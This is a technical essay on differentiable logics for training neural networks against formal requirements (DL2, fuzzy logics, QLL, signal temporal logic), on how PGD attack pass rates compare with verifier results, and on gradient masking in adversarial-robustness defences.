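$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\max_{z\in A}\ \mathbf{1}[\neg\varphi(x,z,\theta)]\Big].$$

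An adversary now searches for a violation $z^*$, and an optimiser changes θ so that the property holds at $z^*$. Neither can use gradients yet, because the indicator is flat almost everywhere.

For the adversary, DL2 replaces the indicator with the loss of the negated formula, $L(\neg\varphi)$. By the theorem, this loss is zero exactly at the violations, so an adversary that always found the global minimum would find a violation whenever one exists. This replacement is exact, but DL2 searches with PGD, which may stop at a local minimum above zero and miss a violation elsewhere.

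For the optimiser, DL2 replaces the true distribution with the training set $T$ and the probability of failure with the average loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim T}\big[L(\varphi)(x,z^*,\theta)\big].$$

The average depends on the size of the violations as well as their number. Suppose one network violates the property at 1% of examples, with a loss of 10 each time, and another violates it at every example, with a loss of 0.05. The average losses are 0.1 and 0.05, so the network that always fails has the lower average loss. Trainers also usually combine the logical loss with the ordinary prediction loss, and the best compromise between the two may leave some violations.

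The choice of $L(\neg\varphi)$ also affects which violation the search returns. This loss is zero at every violation, so the search has no gradient to follow once it reaches one. For example, if the two-input network from the previous section must keep its output at or below 5.1, PGD on $L(\neg\varphi)$ stops at its fifth step, where the output is 5.4, instead of continuing to the maximum of 6. The training loss is then 0.3 instead of 0.9.

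Flinkow and colleagues instead look for the worst violation by searching for the input with the largest $L(\varphi)$. But in DL2 this loss is flat wherever the property holds, like the penalty in the bump example, so a search can get stuck there. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) later use this flatness to argue against DL2 and fuzzy logics. This is a good argument against using those losses in their own set-up, but it doesn't apply to DL2's original adversary, because $L(\neg\varphi)$ slopes towards a violation from inputs where the property holds. A loss that goes below zero when the property holds, such as $t-t'$ without the cut-off, has a slope whether or not the property holds.

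### Turning the "if" part into a box

The condition P could go into the loss along with Q. For the property "if $z$ is within ε of $x$, then the score of the right label exceeds δ", the adversary would have to minimise

$$\max(0,\|x-z\|_\infty-\varepsilon)+\max(0,\text{score}-\delta).$$

The two terms can differ greatly in size, and Fischer and colleagues report that gradient methods then tend to optimize one and not the other. For example, if the score is 12 above δ, a search can lower the sum of the terms by going 0.05 outside the cube whenever this lowers the score by more than 0.05. The point it finds is then outside the input set, so it isn't a violation. DL2 avoids this by removing P from the loss wherever P describes a convex set (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points) and projecting onto that set takes little compute. PGD then searches inside the set and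 optimizes only the term for Q.

In Flinkow and colleagues' framework, constant limits on each input describe such a set. For the distant, slow intruder, the distance is at least 55,948 feet, the own speed is at least 1,145 feet per second and the intruder speed is at most 60 feet per second. The two angles keep their full ranges. These limits form a five-dimensional box, which PGD can search in the same way as a cube.

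"And" intersects two boxes, which gives another box or nothing. "Or" and "not" usually give shapes that aren't boxes. A union of two boxes only needs a separate search in each box. Covering the region outside a five-dimensional box takes up to ten boxes, because each dimension can need one box below its lower limit and one above its upper limit.

Such translations are easy to get wrong. Flinkow and colleagues' worked example lists the 60 among the lower limits, which would train the network on fast intruders instead of slow ones. Their overview of DL2 also swaps the rules for "and" and "or", so "A and B" would have zero loss whenever A held. Both look like misprints, but in a program either one would change the requirement, and the loss could still fall to zero during training.

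A box can't express conditions that link one input to another. Flinkow and colleagues encountered this problem with a controller that keeps a gliding drone on a sloping line by shifting its centre of mass. The height the drone must exceed to be above the line depends on its horizontal position, so the region above the line isn't a box. A box inside that region leaves part of it unsearched, while a box around it imposes Q on inputs where the engineers may not want it.

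The controller still gives some evidence that the method works. One requirement was that the drone must pitch up if it is just above the line, moving fast and pitching down quickly. After ordinary training, the network violated this at every input tested, whether random or found by PGD. After training with DL2, it met the requirement at every random input and passed 95.3% of the PGD attacks, but its typical prediction error on the test data rose from about 3% to about 10% of the output range. With a fuzzy logic, it passed 92.2% of the attacks. All the percentages are multiples of 1/64, so there were probably only 64 test points, and the two logics differ by two of them.

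### What slope does each part of an "and" receive?

Fuzzy logics are much older than DL2 and give each statement a truth value between 0 (false) and 1 (true). Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL) is newer and allows any real number as a value. Lower values are truer, and any value at or below zero counts as true. The table shows how much the value of "A and B" changes when A or B changes slightly. The fuzzy examples start from truth values of 0.3 and 0.4, and the DL2 and QLL examples start from violations of 2 and 1.

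| Logic | Value of "A and B" | Slope for A | Slope for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel (fuzzy) | $\min(a,b)$ | 1 | 0 |
| Łukasiewicz (fuzzy) | $\max(a+b-1,0)$ | 0 | 0 |
| Product (fuzzy) | $ab$ | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| DL2 | $a+b$ | 1 | 1 |
| QLL with $p=1$ | $\ln(e^a+e^b)$ | 0.73 | 0.27 |

When both parts of a conjunction are mostly false, Gödel logic gives a training signal only to the less true part, and Łukasiewicz logic gives no signal to either. Product logic gives both parts a signal, but the signal becomes weak in long formulas. With 100 parts that each have a truth value of 0.9, the slope of the formula's truth value with respect to any one part is about 0.00003.

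Fuzzy logics also have to map comparisons to values from 0 to 1. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the false statement "5 ≤ 3" has a truth value of 0.75, so the true statement "not (5 ≤ 3)" gets 0.25.

Signal temporal logic (STL) describes how something must behave over time, such as a robot that has to visit two places every four seconds. Its statements have a robustness, a number that is positive when the statement holds and negative when it fails. The traditional rule for "and" takes the minimum. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, call the result the shadowing problem: an improvement in one part doesn't show while another part is as low or lower. They define a shadow-lifting "and" as one where, if all parts have the same non-zero value ρ, raising any single part raises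 the whole:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathcal{A}(\rho,\dots,\rho+t,\dots,\rho)>0\quad\text{at } t=0.$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the value of the "and", and the inequality must hold whichever part $t$ is added to.

Varnai and Dimarogonas's own "and" is a weighted average that gives the most weight to the lowest part, with a parameter ν that controls how strongly. When $M$ parts are equal, the result has a slope of $1/M$ with respect to each. However, improving a part can lower the result. With ν = 3 and one part fixed at −1, raising the other from −1 to −0.5 raises the result from −1 to −0.93, but raising it further to 1 lowers the result to −0.998. Over that second stretch, gradient ascent would make the part worse. They show that any "and" with all six of the properties they want must sometimes fall when a part improves.

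In the experiment, a simulated robot made 25 attempts to learn the two-places task under each rule at each of three levels of initial guidance. Successful runs met the task 20 to 25% faster with the new "and" than with the minimum. But with no initial guidance, only 60% of runs with the new "and" found a feasible route, compared with 84% with the minimum. The learning method used sampling instead of gradients, so the experiment is weak evidence about training neural networks.

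QLL's connectives are smooth versions of the maximum and minimum, with a hardness $p$:

$$a\ \text{and}\ b=\tfrac1p\ln\big(e^{pa}+e^{pb}\big),\qquad a\ \text{or}\ b=-\tfrac1p\ln\big(e^{-pa}+e^{-pb}\big).$$

The two slopes of each connective are positive and add up to 1. For "and", the more violated part has the larger slope, and raising $p$ increases it. At $p=5$, violations of 2 and 1 have slopes of 0.993 and 0.007, close to the plain maximum's slopes of 1 and 0.

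The smoothing shifts the boundary between true and false. Joining two parts of equal value with "and" gives a value $\ln 2/p$ higher than either alone, and joining them with "or" gives a value $\ln 2/p$ lower. At $p=5$ the shift is 0.14, so two alternatives that each fail by 0.1 get −0.04 under "or", which counts as true. Flinkow and colleagues' soundness theorem for QLL, that a formula holds exactly when its value is zero or less, therefore applies only in the limit of infinite $p$.

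### Why no "and" has every desirable property

In ordinary logic, "A and A" means the same as A, which makes "and" idempotent. The placing of brackets doesn't matter either, which makes it associative. No numerical "and" can have both properties and also be shadow-lifting. The proof is short if shadow-lifting means, as it does for QLL, that the value strictly increases with each part. Write $a\circ b$ for the value of "and". Then

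$$a\circ(a\circ b)=(a\circ a)\circ b=a\circ b.$$

The first and last expressions have the same left part, $a$. Since the value strictly increases with the right part, the right parts must be equal too, so $a\circ b=b$. The same reasoning with $(a\circ b)\circ b$ gives $a\circ b=a$. These equations can't both be true when $a$ and $b$ differ.

Varnai and Dimarogonas made this point in a remark with an example. If "and" were idempotent and associative, the scores (1, 1, 1+ε) and (1, 1+ε, 1+ε) would both reduce to (1, 1+ε), although the second set should score higher. Their definition of shadow-lifting covers only ties, but the conclusion still follows if the connective is smooth at ties. Differentiating the equation above at a tie shows that each slope equals its square, so a positive slope must be 1. This contradicts idempotence, which requires the two slopes to add up to 1. Ślusarz and colleagues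 wrote that the original proof fails in their framework and left the question open. None of the six logics they compare is a counterexample.

Every differentiable logic must therefore lack at least one of these properties. The minimum isn't shadow-lifting. DL2 isn't idempotent, so writing the same condition twice doubles its weight. Varnai and Dimarogonas's "and" isn't associative, so combining three conditions at once gives a different score from combining them in pairs. QLL isn't idempotent either, but writing a condition twice changes the score by only $\ln 2/p$.

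Some of these properties now have machine-checked proofs. *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (2024) used Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof, to confirm shadow-lifting for Varnai and Dimarogonas's connective. Varnai and Dimarogonas had written out only one of the two cases, and the formal proof covers both. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) extended this work in Rocq, Coq's new name. In it, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues reported errors in the earlier formulas that scale fuzzy comparisons to between 0 and 1. The 2023 paper had given no proof of the scaling because it seemed obviously right.

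### What happens to "for all"

When a variable can take only finitely many values, "for all" is a long "and" with one part for each value, so it works the same way as "and" in each logic. DL2 adds up the violations of the parts, and Gödel logic takes their lowest truth value.

Averages are another option. *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020) uses

$$1-\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(1-a_i)^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

where the $a_i$ are truth values. At $p=1$ this is the ordinary mean, and as $p$ grows it approaches the minimum. Suppose a property is fully true at 999 inputs and fully false at one. The value is 0.999 at $p=1$, 0.97 at $p=2$, 0.50 at $p=10$ and 0.07 at $p=100$, whereas the true minimum is 0. *Logic Tensor Networks* accordingly describes a low $p$ as meaning "some" and a higher one as "most". For $p$ above 1, as *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) points out, the slope is greatest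 for the lowest truth values, so training concentrates on the worst inputs in the list. It has no effect on inputs that aren't in the list.

An infinite input set needs something else. DL2 leaves "for all" out of its formula language and hands it to PGD. Ślusarz and colleagues wanted to bring it inside, so that one set of rules would cover a whole formula, including quantifiers within quantifiers. They defined the value of "for all" as a "minimised expected value". Let $g(x)$ be the value of the rest of the formula at $x$, with higher values truer, let $p(x)$ be the probability density, and let $x_{\min}$ be the point where $g$ is lowest. The definition is

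$$\mathbb{E}_{\min}[g(X)]=\lim_{\gamma\to0}\int_{\|x-x_{\min}\|\le\gamma}p(x)\,g(x)\,dx.$$

As printed, this limit is zero whenever $p$ and $g$ are bounded, because the ball around $x_{\min}$ shrinks to a point. For example, if $x$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and $g$ is always −0.8, the integral over a ball of radius γ is −1.6γ, which tends to 0 instead of −0.8. In Ślusarz and colleagues' version of DL2, values range from minus infinity to 0, and 0 means true. The printed definition would therefore make every for-all formula with bounded values true, which contradicts their theorem that DL2 is sound. In Gödel logic, 0 means false, so every such formula would be false.

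Dividing the integral by the probability of the ball solves the problem. If $g$ and $p$ are continuous at $x_{\min}$ and $p$ is positive there, the limit is the minimum, $g(x_{\min})$, which doesn't depend on the distribution. Ślusarz and colleagues considered using the minimum directly but rejected it because they thought it wouldn't cover DL2's implementation, which involves an expectation. But DL2 takes the expectation over the training examples $x$ and searches for a minimum over $z$, so one quantifier doesn't need to cover both. Using an extreme value is also standard elsewhere. For example, *Quantifier Elimination and Craig Interpolation, Quantitatively* (2025) treats "there exists" as a supremum over all values of the variable.

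Even with the minimum, two equivalent formulas can have different losses. For example, "for all $x$, A and B" means the same as "for all $x$, A, and for all $x$, B". Suppose A has a violation of 1 at one input, B has a violation of 1 at another, and there are no others. In DL2, the worst loss for "A and B" is 1, but the worst losses for A and B separately add up to 2. Among the logics Ślusarz and colleagues compared, only Gödel's gives the same value both ways, but its "and" passes a gradient to only one part. Their experiments sampled inputs at random instead of using or searching for the minimum, and they left methods of finding it to future work.

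Later papers by some of the same authors don't repair the definition. Affeldt and colleagues omit quantifiers to simplify the language, so their machine-checked results concern formulas without "for all". In the QLL papers, Flinkow and colleagues write the quantifier as a supremum over the cube, outside the logic, and approximate it with PGD. Capucci and colleagues prove that QLL's loss measures how far a formula is provable, in a logic where proofs have degrees, but only for formulas without quantifiers.

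Flinkow and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no bound linking QLL's loss to the original yes-or-no requirement. For a single input and a plain "and", the formula does give a bound, because the smooth maximum is never below the true maximum. If the smooth maximum is zero or less, every part holds. Extending this to the whole cube would require the largest value in the cube, or an upper bound on it, but PGD gives only a lower bound.

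## How much of what the search reports does a verifier confirm?

When PGD finds no violation around an image, either none exists or PGD missed one. A verifier can determine which if the network is small enough. In their 2026 paper on QLL, Flinkow and colleagues compared the results of an attack and a verifier on the same trained networks. Their 2025 paper gave only attack pass rates, including the 95.3% for the drone controller, and they acknowledged in it that training with a logical loss gives almost no formal guarantees.

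Suppose the attack and the verifier examine the same images. Let $a$ be the attack pass rate, $v$ the verified rate, $u$ the share of images on which the verifier runs out of time, and $s$ the true share around which the requirement holds. Then

$$v\le s\le \min(a,\;v+u).$$

For a share $a-s$ of the images, the attack missed a nearby violation. This share is between $a-v-u$ and $a-v$. Using $a-v$ as the gap counts every undecided image that passed the attack as a missed violation, which may greatly overestimate the gap.

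### How a complete verifier decides, and why it times out

The verifier in this experiment was Marabou, which combines linear programming with a search through cases. Once Marabou has fixed every ReLU as on or off, the network is a linear function, and Marabou can use linear programming to check quickly whether that function can break the requirement.

The two-input network from the section on robust optimisation has two ReLUs, so there are four cases. Suppose its output must stay at or below 7. With both ReLUs on, the output is $5x_1+x_2$, which is at most 6 on the square. With only the first on, it is $x_1-x_2+1$, which is at most 3. With only the second on, it is $4x_1+2x_2-1$, which is at most 5, and with both off it is 0. These bounds prove the requirement. If the limit were 5, the first case would contain violations such as (1, 1), and the verifier would return one of them.

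With $n$ ReLUs there are up to $2^n$ cases. Verifiers avoid most of them by first bounding the input of each unit. A unit whose input cannot change sign within the input set needs no split, and the verifier can drop a group of cases once the bounds rule out a violation in all of them. But 40 units whose inputs could still change sign allow about a trillion cases, and a larger input set leaves more such units. For the MNIST networks trained with QLL, Marabou ran out of time on 0.8% of images at a radius of 0.1 and on 30.0% at 0.2.

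### What Flinkow and colleagues measured

The experiment used the datasets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothes, shoes and bags in ten classes) and Dice (340 photographs of a die with three faces showing). Flinkow and colleagues kept the networks small so that Marabou had a chance of finishing. The image networks have two convolutional layers, with four and eight channels, followed by two ordinary layers.

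On MNIST, the right label had to keep the highest score under any change of up to 0.2 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. On Fashion-MNIST, the right label for a piece of clothing had to outscore every footwear label, and the right label for footwear had to outscore every clothing label, under any change of up to 0.1 per pixel. On Dice, the network had to predict exactly one face from each pair of opposite faces under any change of up to 4/255 per pixel.

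For each logic, they trained five networks with the same settings but different random seeds. They then attacked the networks with AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size, using 20 steps and two restarts, or 30 steps and three restarts on Dice. They limited Marabou to 30 seconds per image. Even with this limit, verification took almost nine days of computing, more than twice as long as training.

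One version of the attack climbed the loss of the logic used in training, and the other always climbed QLL's loss. The table gives averages over the seeds, as percentages of test images.

| Requirement | Training | Pass rate, own loss | Pass rate, QLL loss | Verified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST label | ordinary | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MNIST label | Gödel | 94.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
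| MNIST label | DL2 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 | 26.4 |
| MNIST label | QLL | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 | 30.0 |
| Clothing and footwear | ordinary | – | 35.8 | 19.0 | 1.8 |
| Clothing and footwear | DL2 | 99.8 | 61.8 | 31.0 | 36.6 |
| Clothing and footwear | QLL | 99.0 | 99.0 | 87.2 | 12.0 |
| Dice, exactly one | Gödel | 85.8 | 24.5 | 2.9 | 10.3 |
| Dice, exactly one | DL2 | 90.0 | 34.1 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Dice, exactly one | QLL | 51.5 | 49.7 | 14.7 | 5.9 |

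The paper's main results table reports the first kind of attack for every logic, and an appendix reports the second. In the main table, Gödel training appears 94.7% successful on MNIST, although Marabou can verify nothing. Flinkow and colleagues conclude that attack pass rates are typically "vastly unrepresentative" of the verified rate.

### Much of the gap comes from a broken search

On the same Gödel networks, a second attack using QLL's loss instead of Gödel's cut the pass rate from 94.7% to 0.3%. Marabou verified 0.0% and left 0.4% undecided, so the second attack's result almost exactly matches the verifier's.

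The first attack had barely worked, finding violations around 5.3% of the images, while 4.7% of random points in the cubes were violations. Gödel's loss, like DL2's, is flat wherever the requirement holds, so the search usually had no slope to follow.

The same flat loss had guided the search during training, so the search found few violations to train on. The resulting networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones and about as easy to fool. The similarity is clearer for a second Dice requirement, never to predict both of two opposite faces. For this requirement, the Gödel and Łukasiewicz networks match the ordinary ones to the last decimal in accuracy and in all the verifier's results, so the logical loss probably had no effect on them.

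The Gödel result is therefore good evidence against testing a network only with the search used to train it, but it's a poor basis for estimating how much a competent search misses.

DL2's pass rate on clothing and footwear needs a similar correction, because it falls from 99.8% to 61.8% under the QLL attack. Marabou's results put the true pass rate between 31.0% and 67.6%. That range includes 61.8%, so the QLL attack may have missed almost nothing, or it may have missed violations for up to 31% of the images.

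QLL's result on MNIST is just as uncertain. Its pass rate of 67.7% lies between the 46.0% that Marabou verified and the 76.0% that would hold if every undecided case were safe. Marabou found violations around only 24.0% of its images, compared with 32.3% for the attack, so the attack probably succeeded on some of the images where Marabou ran out of time.

### On Dice, a better attack still misses violations

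For the Dice networks, however, 49.7% of images passed the QLL attack after QLL training with the exactly-one requirement. Marabou verified only 14.7% of all images and left 5.9% undecided, so at least 29% had a violation nearby that the attack missed.

The same thing happened throughout the Dice experiments, which cover 22 combinations of requirement and training method, counting different settings of the same logic separately. In every combination, the stronger of the two attacks missed a violation on at least 11% of images, and the highest share was 48%.

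Flinkow and colleagues don't explain why Dice is harder to attack. It may be because the requirements contain "or". To break the exactly-one rule for a pair of faces, a search can push both scores up or both down, and it may start in the direction that fails. The search used only three restarts, so running it with more would test this.

The verifier and the attack might also have checked slightly different things. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, warn that researchers have found mismatches between training objectives and verified properties even for simple robustness requirements. Flinkow and colleagues used the same formula for training and verification, which makes such a mismatch less likely. Verifiers may also model the network with exact real numbers, while the network itself runs on rounded ones. Rounding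 should matter only for violations very close to the boundary, so it is unlikely to account for tens of percentage points.

Sampling error is a bigger concern for the other two datasets. The attack covered all 10,000 test images, but Marabou checked only a random subset. Nearly all its results on these datasets are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests it checked 100 images for each of the five networks. An estimate from a subset of that size can easily be off by five percentage points. On Dice, the percentages are consistent with a check of all 68 test images, so sampling error probably isn't a problem there.

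The results also vary widely between seeds. On MNIST, QLL's verified rate has a mean of 46.0% and a standard deviation of 23.2 points. DL2's has a mean of 10.4% and a standard deviation of 21.6 points, as would happen if Marabou verified about half the images for one network and almost none for the other four. With so few seeds, small differences between logics are weak evidence that one is better than another.

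Flinkow and colleagues also write that the gap between attack pass rate and verified rate is consistently smaller with QLL. Their results include exceptions, such as the exactly-one requirement, where the gap is 37 points with QLL and 31 with Varnai and Dimarogonas's connectives. Flinkow and colleagues call the experiments "purely demonstrative", which seems right given the 272 training photographs for Dice. The experiments show that a reasonable attack can miss many violations, but not how many it would typically miss on larger networks.

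### When attack and verifier agree

For some networks trained only with PGD, the attack's results were nearly right. On clothing and footwear, the QLL networks had a pass rate of 99.0%, and Marabou found violations around 0.8% of the images it checked. With QLL's hardness set to 1 instead of 5, the pass rate was 99.4%, the verified rate was 97.4%, and 2.0% of cases were left undecided. Accuracy was 84.4%, three percentage points lower than with ordinary training.

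Agreement was even closer for another MNIST requirement, that the right label's score stay at or above 0.7 within a radius of 0.1. Every image passed the attack, and Marabou verified 93.4% of them and found no violations. On Fashion-MNIST, with a threshold of 0.6 and a radius of 0.2, it verified 99.0% and again found no violations. However, this requirement is easy to meet, because a network can add the same large constant to all ten scores, which raises the right score above the threshold without changing any prediction.

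AD-CERT is a third case, since the verifier confirmed nearly all the CIFAR-10 images that passed AutoAttack at 8/255.

These examples show that a search can come close to the truth, but they are not a fair sample of adversarially trained networks. Close agreement can only appear where the verifier finishes most of its cases, which favours easy requirements and networks whose training made them easy to verify. Melis and colleagues describe networks trained on attacks alone as generally difficult to verify, so for most of them the size of the gap between the search result and the truth is unknown.

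### How large a network can a verifier handle?

A stronger verifier than Marabou would have left fewer cases undecided. Flinkow and colleagues chose Marabou because it accepts a wider range of properties than some other tools. It did not compete in VNN-COMP 2026, the annual competition for neural network verifiers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, bounds many cases at once on a graphics processor and splits a case only where its bounds are too loose.

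Some of the competition's largest networks have very few inputs. Ladner and colleagues list an image generator with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and another network with up to 67 million parameters and two inputs. The standard image-classification problems vary thousands of pixel values at once, but their networks have only 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. Tools may still time out on many of the problems set in the competition. Large language models are at least a thousand times bigger than these image classifiers.

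Verification software is also getting easier to build. The coding agent Claude Code wrote the second-place tool, Vibecheck, in two months. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, placed ninth of 13 entries. It runs PGD, then tries two quick methods of bounding the output, and never splits the problem into cases.

SobolBox, which came twelfth, relies on search where a verifier is supposed to give a proof. It samples the input set, searches for extreme outputs near the most promising samples, and can report that a requirement holds if no output within the extremes it found would violate it. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". The scoring rules discourage such guesses, since a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150.

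Even a violation can be hard to confirm when it lies close to the boundary. Earlier competitions allowed a small numerical tolerance on the input limits and the output condition, so one tool could prove a requirement while another produced a violation that relied on the tolerance, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required the input to lie exactly within the stated limits and reran the network in a fixed software environment. If the output then broke the requirement only when a tolerance of 0.0001 was allowed, the tool still got full points, but the result no longer counted against another tool's proof.

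### Proofs that cover every input in ordinary software

It can be much easier to prove things about conventional programs than about neural networks. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal-methods company, in which the language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

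The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing is a search, so it has the same weakness as PGD.

The project turned existing fuzz tests into for-all requirements. A fuzz test feeds generated data into one part of a library, and the requirement is that no data makes that test program fail. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of these programs and show that each exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input under 64 MB. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits.

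Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, puts the total length of the proofs at 180 million lines. Nobody has to read them or trust Claude's reasoning, because the proof checker Rocq checks each step. People do have to trust the checker and the formal statement of the problem, which includes a model of the RISC-V processor and of Linux. A proof could fail to apply to a real machine that behaves differently from the model. The guarantee also covers only the code that each test program exercises, up to the size limit.

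While attempting the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that search by fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One was a buffer overflow (a write past the end of a block of memory) in the widely used library libexpat. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression method follows its published specification, which is a stronger property than not crashing.

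The proofs are feasible because programs have structure that allows short arguments. Suppose a loop reads a file one byte at a time. If the current position starts inside the buffer and each pass keeps it there, it stays inside however long the file is. Trained networks rarely have this kind of regularity, so their verifiers have to compute bounds and split the problem into cases. Programs are also easier to repair, because a programmer can fix a faulty line in a library and keep most of the proof, whereas a retrained network needs a new proof.

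## Why does a search miss violations that exist?

On the Gödel networks of the previous section, one attack gave a pass rate of 94.7% and another gave 0.3%. Uesato and colleagues define the obscurity of a network to a search as the true worst-case loss minus the loss that the search finds:

$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta,A)=L(\theta)-\hat L(\theta,A).$$

If the loss is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, obscurity is the share of images that have a nearby violation the search misses. The true loss is usually unknown, but any stronger search gives a lower bound on obscurity. For the Gödel networks and the first attack, that bound is 94.4 percentage points.

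### Training can defeat the search

Training against a search minimises $\hat L$, which equals $L$ minus the obscurity, so the training loss also falls when the obscurity rises.

Gradient masking is a common way for this to happen. The violations remain, but the slope of the loss no longer leads to them. Take a classifier with two classes and one input $x$ between 0 and 1, and suppose the right class outscores the wrong one by $1-2x$. Every $x$ above 0.5 is a violation. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is here

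$$\ln\big(1+e^{-(1-2x)}\big).$$

At $x=0$ the slope of the loss is 0.54, so PGD climbs from there to the worst input, $x=1$, where the loss is 1.31. Multiplying both scores by 200 doesn't change the classifier's decision at any $x$, so the violations are the same. But the slope at $x=0$ is now about $5\times10^{-85}$, which rounds to zero in single precision. PGD therefore stays at $x=0$ however many steps it takes, as it did on the flat region around the bump in the first section. It finds a loss of zero instead of 1.31, although the true worst-case loss has risen to 200.

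Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found the same effect in a published CIFAR-10 network. Its gradient was zero for almost every pixel, and dividing its scores by a constant made PGD work again. They also designed a loss that divides the gap between the top two scores by the gap between the first and third, so multiplying all the scores by a positive constant doesn't change the loss. Against another network, PGD gave a pass rate of 89.48% with cross-entropy and 0.00% with a version of the new loss.

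The thermometer encoding defence shows what happens when training uses a search poorly suited to the network's design. The encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, which makes ordinary gradients useless. The designers wrote a special search for these inputs and trained the network against seven steps of it. The network's pass rate against that search was 80%.

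Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked the same network with a better search. They ran the encoding unchanged to get the output, but calculated slopes as if the encoding were a smooth function. The pass rate fell to 30%, below the 47% they measured for a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained with PGD and no encoding. In the designers' own tests, images made to fool a different network had lowered the accuracy to 67%. That attack had no access to the network but did better than the designers' search, which had full access, a sign that the search was missing violations.

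### Better searches in 2018

Uesato and colleagues tested several defences with searches suited to each. One of these searches, SPSA, needs no gradient. It measures the loss at two points on opposite sides of the current image, a small but finite distance apart, and repeats this in thousands of random directions to estimate which direction increases the loss. The table gives pass rates at a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

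| Defence | Earlier kind of attack | New attack | Search used in the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | 75% | under 10% | SPSA |
| Denoiser (ImageNet) | 75% | 0% | PGD on the whole system |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | 36% | about 1% | PGD on the average over random choices |
| JPEG compression (ImageNet) | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
| PGD training (CIFAR-10) | 47% | 51% | SPSA |

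PixelDefend moves each image towards a more probable one, according to a generative model, before classifying it. This takes many steps, and the gradient vanishes as it passes back through them. SPSA avoids this problem but is slow, so Uesato and colleagues could test only 100 images. They note that a longer search might have found more violations.

The denoiser is a neural network that cleans up the image before classification. Its gradients work normally, but its designers missed violations because they tested it with images made to fool the classifier alone, not the denoiser and classifier together. Ordinary PGD on the combined system found a violation around every image.

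PGD training was the exception. SPSA was the weaker attack there, and it succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were claimed, but not proven, to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partly. Some of the seven used steps with no useful slope, such as thermometer encoding, so the attack used a smooth substitute for those steps. Others added randomness, which makes any single gradient misleading, so the attack averaged over many random draws. The rest ran long internal computations in which gradients vanish or explode, so the attack replaced those computations with an approximation.

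Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of masking:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- An attack without access to the network does better than one with access.
- An attack that may change the image without limit still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds violations where gradient search finds none.
- A larger radius does not make the attack more successful.

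### Testing practice since then

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines four attacks, one of which, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. They ran all four on 49 published networks without random components. For 48 of them, the share of images that withstood every attack was lower than the pass rate in the original paper, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. Using different attacks mattered because most of them failed badly on at least one network. For example, one attack found no violations in a network where Square Attack cut the pass rate from 79% to 20%.

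The warning signs still reveal searches that miss violations. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested classifiers that read marks on ballots. One classifier remained 16% accurate under an iterative attack that could change every pixel to any value, even though such an attack could replace the image with one from another class. *Keep It Real* (2025) examined defences that compress an image before classifying it. All but one of the models failed under 400 steps of PGD at a large radius, and the paper attributes the remaining model's apparent robustness to masking.

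Passing the checks is much weaker evidence. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, point out that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although some cases of masking show none of them. Running the same search for longer is weaker still. *MemLoss* (2025) reports that raising PGD from 40 steps to 1,000 lowered the pass rate only from 52.23% to 52.10%, and treats this as a sign that masking was absent. But in the two-class example, PGD from $x=0$ would also give the same result after 40 steps and after 1,000. *MemLoss* also uses AutoAttack, which is better evidence.

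A gradient-free check also has to be strong enough to find violations by itself. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compared SPSA with PGD on kernel machines, which classify an input by its similarity to training examples, and on two neural networks. SPSA was weaker than PGD on every model family except one, and the paper concludes that the others don't mask their gradients. But its SPSA attack estimated each gradient from only 16 or 32 samples. Uesato and colleagues used 8,192 in their main experiments, and when they cut this to 256, SPSA left an undefended ImageNet network with 29% accuracy instead of 0%. The images in the kernel study are far smaller and should need fewer samples, but SPSA with so few samples could be weaker than PGD even on a model with masked gradients.

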